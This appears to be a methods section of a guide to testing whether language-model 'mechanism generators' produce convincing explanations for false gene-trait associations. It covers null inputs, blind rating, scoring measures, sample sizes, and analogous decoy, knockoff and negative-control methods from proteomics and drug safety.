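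Drug-safety researchers have a good method for building swapped pairs. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, started with 62 pairs of drugs and side effects that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had added to drug labels in 2013. They then re-paired the same drugs and side effects at random to make 75 null pairs, and checked that no drug's label listed the side effect it was now paired with. Each drug or side effect could appear at most one more time in one group than in the other, so a system would gain little by using a drug's notoriety as a clue. Scoring each gene separately, as Yuan and colleagues did, removes the same kind of clue.

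For gene-trait pairs, swapping one blood fat for another makes a harder null than swapping cholesterol for hair colour. But the new pair is also more likely to be real, because many genes affect several related traits.

Reversing an association tests whether the explanation depends on the direction of the effect. The tester has to start from a real association whose direction is known and show the generator the true and reversed versions separately. The wording should refer to the gene's activity ("higher activity raises the trait"), because the direction of a variant's effect depends on which allele the study counted.

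Chance hits take more work to produce. The tester randomly reassigns the trait values among the participants, repeats the association study and gives the generator the genes near the strongest results. At the usual genome-wide threshold, a scan of shuffled data returns only about 0.05 false associations on average, so collecting 400 would take about 8,000 scans. It is more practical to take the strongest few loci from each scan, whatever their p-values, and omit p-values from the prompt for both real and null loci. The extra work is worthwhile because false hits can look more meaningful than random genes, as they did in the fruit fly simulations.

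*From Residuals to Reasons* used a control of this kind on a system that writes formulas, with explanations, to correct another model's predictions. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes in a dataset on protein production, 8 of the 10 formulas still passed the system's quality filter, a false-alarm rate of 80% by that measure. But together the formulas barely improved the predictions. The share of variation explained rose by 0.019, compared with 0.236 for the real data. Six of the eight had almost no effect, and the other two gave contradictory accounts of whether two ingredients reinforce or compete with each other. The apparent false-alarm rate therefore depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a success.

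Some refuted associations involve confounding, which shuffled inputs lack. However, testing with refuted associations risks leakage. For example, a current model may reject the link between the serotonin transporter gene and depression because its training data included the studies that refuted it. The best test cases are associations that researchers refuted after the model's training data ended, but there may be few of these at any one time.

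### Running the test

The following protocol should work for most generators.

1. Before running anything, write down the prompt, the number of attempts per input, the definition of a convincing story and the result that would count as a pass.
2. Collect real associations that researchers published after the model's training data ended and confirmed in an independent sample.
3. Build several kinds of null input from the table. Give them the same format, length and wording as the real associations.
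4. Mix the inputs, hide the labels and run the complete procedure that users would follow, with an explicit option to decline.
5. Have raters who do not know the labels judge every story and estimate the chance that the association is real.
6. Reveal the labels and calculate the results separately for each kind of null.

The pass mark should be specific. Eftekharizadeh, for example, required that the null reproduce less than half of the effect, judged by the upper end of the confidence interval. The shuffled-label null clearly failed that standard.

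The test should give the generator as many attempts as it gets in normal use, because keeping the best of several explanations raises the false-alarm rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn against a shallow control that only switches off the signal to the generator and omits this selection step.

The test also needs to measure what happens when the generator can decline. *From Residuals to Reasons* added one sentence to the prompt that allowed the model to decline if it saw no structure worth a formula. The model never declined in five runs on the real data, and its predictions were about as good as before. On the shuffled data, it declined in four of five runs. This is encouraging, but with only five runs, the true rate of declining on shuffled data could be from about 28% to 99%. Running every input both with and without the option would show how much of the false-alarm rate comes from the prompt.

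Blind raters help only if the text doesn't reveal the answer in other ways. If stories about null inputs are shorter or contain more hedging, raters may respond to those differences. This is acceptable if the generator always writes about null inputs this way, but not if the tester's formatting caused the differences.

*From Residuals to Reasons* also had two people who weren't experts in the field rate 100 explanations the system wrote after the researchers permuted the ingredient names. They flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true ingredients, while the three AI judges each flagged 55 to 69. On a smaller set, the judges' average score for plausibility fell from 3.9 to 2.4 out of 5 after the permutation, but readability hardly changed (4.3 and 4.2). Raters should therefore judge whether the association is real, since a general quality score could hide the difference. They should also rate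 correct explanations the same way, because flagging 80 of 100 incorrect explanations would mean little if they also flagged 70 of 100 correct ones.

Recent associations reduce leakage, though they are harder to find. Harpaz and colleagues began with 975 label changes from a single year and kept only 91 after removing those that were not really new or not suitable for testing. The null inputs should look as recent as the real associations. If all the real associations involve newly described genes and all the nulls involve familiar ones, a model could separate them by date.

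### Nulls that turn out to be real

A null input is often a real association that nobody has found yet. One widely used set of drug-safety cases lists the antibiotic gatifloxacin as not causing acute liver injury, but *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* points out that the same set lists six closely related antibiotics as causing it. If a system flagged gatifloxacin, that would count as a false alarm, even though the system's reasoning might be sound.

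Contamination of this kind makes a system look worse than it is. If a share c of the null inputs is real, and the generator treats them like other real associations, then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − c) × true false-alarm rate + c × hit rate

Suppose a generator's true false-alarm rate is 5% and its hit rate is 90%. If 10% of the nulls are actually real associations, the measured false-alarm rate is 13.5%, and the likelihood ratio appears to be 6.7 instead of 18. A few mislabelled nulls distort the measurement more when the generator is better.

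*Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* describes a stricter rule for drugs, in which a side effect could serve as a null for a drug only if it was not a listed reaction to any drug in the same class. A tester could apply the same idea to genes by excluding gene-trait pairs in which a close relative of the gene, or a gene that works directly with it, affects the trait.

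Some associations will be wrongly labeled as null, so an expert who hasn't seen the generator's answers should recheck a sample of the nulls afterwards. Rechecking only the nulls that the generator accepted, and removing any that now seem plausible, would lower the false-alarm rate for almost any system. It would also make whether an association counts as null depend on how persuasive the generator's explanation was.

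### Four ways to score the results

Suppose each input receives a score, with higher scores for more convincing stories and the lowest possible score for declining. The simplest way to compare two systems is to fix the hit rate. The tester finds the cut-off t that, say, 80% of the real associations reach, and then calculates

false-alarm rate at 80% hits = null inputs scoring at least t / all null inputs

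This prevents a system from looking good merely because it is strict or lenient. It is best to choose t on one half of the real associations and confirm the hit rate on the other half. When scores bunch around a few values, as GPT-4o's did for gene sets, there may be no cut-off that gives a hit rate of exactly 80%, and the tester should report the nearest achievable rate.

The AUROC is the share of real–null pairs in which the real association scores higher, with ties counted as half. It is a convenient summary because it does not depend on a cut-off, but it also counts performance at cut-offs that no researcher would use, such as one that accepts half of all null inputs. Two systems with the same AUROC can have very different false-alarm rates at a strict cut-off.

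The likelihood ratio needs an interval. If a of n₁ real associations and b of n₀ null inputs receive convincing stories, the usual approximation for the standard error of its logarithm is

SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀)

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by exp(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by exp(1.96 × SE). This formula assumes the inputs are independent. If the generator writes five stories about each locus, the tester should treat the locus as the unit, because the five stories are likely to succeed or fail together.

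The fourth measure is calibration, which applies when the generator or a rater states a probability. The tester groups the answers by stated probability and checks what share of each group is real. A common summary is

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average stated probability − share that is real|

Calibration depends on what share of the tested associations are real. Suppose that half of the associations in a test are real, and that those given a probability of 80% are real 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a field where only one association in ten is real, the same answers would have odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. A probability that was well calibrated in the test would be far too high in that field unless someone adjusted it for the base rate.

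Tewari and colleagues had no stated probabilities, so they used the share of ten runs in which a model listed a connection. They caution that this share is very sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Its calibration should therefore be checked at the temperature users will have before it is treated as a probability.

### What two results mean at a 10% base rate

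If 100 of 1,000 reported associations are real, a generator with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 75% produces convincing explanations for 90 real associations and 675 false ones. An association with a convincing explanation then has about a 12% chance of being real, less than two percentage points above the 10% chance it had without one.

Tan and colleagues' check of gene-set functions has a hit rate of 83.2% and a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, so a pass raises the same 10% chance to about 59%. This result is far more useful than the first generator's, even though the hit rate is lower.

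The intervals below assume that a tester measured these rates with 1,000 real associations and 1,000 null inputs.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) | Chance that the association is real (same interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 (1.15–1.25) | 12% (11–12%) |
| 83.2% | 6.4% | 13 (10–17) | 59% (53–65%) |

The first result is statistically significant because its interval excludes 1, but it is almost useless in practice. If a paper reported only that its generator separated real from null inputs "significantly", readers couldn't tell which row its result resembled.

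With 100 inputs of each kind and the same rates, the second likelihood ratio could range from about 6 to 28, and the chance that the association is real from 40% to 75%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the null inputs, because so few of them produce false alarms. A tester with a limited budget should therefore usually spend more of it on null inputs than on real associations.

### How many null inputs a test needs

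A false-alarm rate of 5% is much better than one of 10%. With a hit rate of 80%, the likelihood ratios are 16 and 8, so a convincing explanation would raise a 10% chance that an association is real to 64% at the lower false-alarm rate and 47% at the higher one. But a small test can't distinguish the two rates. This table gives the 95% interval around each observed rate.

| Null inputs | Observed rate of 5% | Observed rate of 10% |
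|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2–11.2% | 5.5–17.4% |
| 400 | 3.3–7.6% | 7.4–13.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.8–6.5% | 8.3–12.0% |

To plan a comparison between two systems, a tester can use the standard formula for two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with an average of p:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Comparing two systems with true rates of 5% and 10% takes about 435 null inputs per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Checking whether one system with a true rate of 5% is better than a fixed standard of 10% takes about 240 null inputs.

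Giving both systems the same null inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed. About 155 would be enough if every input that fooled the better system also fooled the worse one, but the tester would still need about 435 if the two systems' mistakes were unrelated.

These numbers apply to each kind of null. Testing all six kinds with 435 inputs each would produce 2,610 stories per system, which is a lot for experts to read. It makes sense to start with random genes, which take almost no effort to generate, and stop if the system explains most of them. A small test with no false alarms is only weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be nearly 10% after 30 null inputs without one.

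### Decoy databases in proteomics

Some fields already include null inputs in routine work. In proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, researchers break proteins into short chains called peptides and measure them with a mass spectrometer. Software matches each measurement to a peptide in a database, and some of the matches are wrong. To estimate how many, researchers add decoys to the database, which are peptides with shuffled or reversed sequences. A wrong match should be about as likely to be to a decoy as to a real peptide, so the number of decoy matches approximates the number of wrong matches to real peptides.

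The aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, examined how researchers check whether the software succeeds. The usual method, called entrapment, adds peptides that should not be in the sample, often from another species, without telling the software which ones they are. If the software reports N_T original peptides and N_E added ones, and the added database is r times as large as the original, an estimated upper bound on the false share is

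N_E × (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E)

Suppose the two databases are the same size and the software reports 950 original peptides and 50 added ones. The 50 known mistakes suggest up to about 50 more among the 950 original peptides, so the estimated false discovery rate is 10%. Many researchers leave out the 1/r term and get 5%, which is only a lower bound. Wen and colleagues found that just 3 of 17 published analyses had used entrapment correctly. In their own tests of three popular programs for one type of data, none consistently kept the false discovery rate at its stated level.

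The same method would work for a mechanism generator in everyday use. A laboratory with 100 unverified loci could mix in 100 null loci, hide the labels and see which ones the generator explains convincingly. If it convincingly explains 80 of the unverified loci and 20 of the nulls, up to about 20 of the 80 are probably false. This estimate holds only if the false loci in the laboratory's list are no easier to explain convincingly than the nulls, so the choice of nulls matters a great deal.

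Earlier steps in an analysis can bias the comparison. Yi and Fu (2026) explain in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* that some searches first discard unlikely proteins, and may discard the added sequences more often than the real ones. Too few added sequences then reach the final step, so the estimated error rate is too low. A pipeline that drops little-studied genes before querying a language model could have the same problem.

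### Knockoffs in genetics

A shuffled copy of a genetic variant would be a poor null because shuffling breaks the variant's correlation with the neighbouring variants that people inherit along with it. Knockoffs avoid this problem. *Spatial Knockoff Bayesian Variable Selection in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2024) describes them as artificial variables that are independent of the trait but have correlations closely resembling those among the original variables.

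*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced the method for ordinary linear models. Each variant competes with its own knockoff. The analysis calculates how important each of the two is for predicting the trait and subtracts the knockoff's importance from the original's to give a difference W. If a variant has no effect, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Large negative values therefore indicate how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. In a common version of the method, the researcher chooses the smallest cut-off t for which

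(1 + number of variants with W ≤ −t) / (number of variants with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. Later versions can handle more variables than people. They require knowing how the variants vary together, but *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that small mistakes in estimating this raise the false discovery rate only in proportion. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) extends the approach to studies that publish only summary results, and applies it to nine studies of Alzheimer's disease.

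Knockoffs can't test a mechanism generator directly, because a knockoff variant occupies the same place in the genome as the original and the generator would receive the same gene names for both. They are more useful before the generator runs, to reduce the number of false associations it receives. This raises the base rate of real associations, so an association with the same explanation is more likely to be real.

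### Negative controls in drug safety

Decoys and knockoffs are artificial, but drug-safety researchers often use negative controls, which are real pairs they believe to be unrelated. For example, one negative control in a comparison of the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin was ingrown nails, which neither drug should cause (*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*). If the data still show an association, something other than the drugs must have produced it.

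*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for using a single negative control to detect bias. The control must have no causal link with the drug or outcome under study, and it must be subject to the same sources of bias. The second condition allows negative controls to detect confounding.

Another approach uses many controls to measure the typical bias, and doesn't require each one to match the association of interest so closely. Bots and colleagues mention applications with 37 and 67 controls. Researchers calculate the average error μ and the spread σ of the estimates for the controls, then test a new estimate with

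z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + SE²)

where SE is the new estimate's own standard error. The adjustment can be large. In *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*, a repeat of one earlier study found significantly raised risks for almost all the negative controls. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 controls were significant before calibration and none afterwards.

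However, the choice of controls can determine the result. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* (İnkaya and Güngör, 2026) compared side effects of four prostate cancer drugs. Five of the first twelve negative controls were side effects listed on the drugs' labels, so İnkaya and Güngör rebuilt the set. With the new controls, 41 of 72 pairs that should have shown no association were significant before calibration, although chance alone would produce about four. After calibration and a correction for multiple tests, one way of estimating σ left none of the 32 associations of interest significant, and another left six. İnkaya and Güngör consider both defensible and conclude that the data cannot settle the question.

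Testers of mechanism generators could use this idea to build confounded nulls, which none of the shuffled inputs provide. The association between ancestry-related variants and eating with chopsticks would be a simple case, but a generator would probably reject it based on the trait's name alone. A harder null would use a trait that sounds biological but differs between populations only because of diet, climate or medical practice. Researchers would first have to establish that these factors fully explain the differences in each trait.
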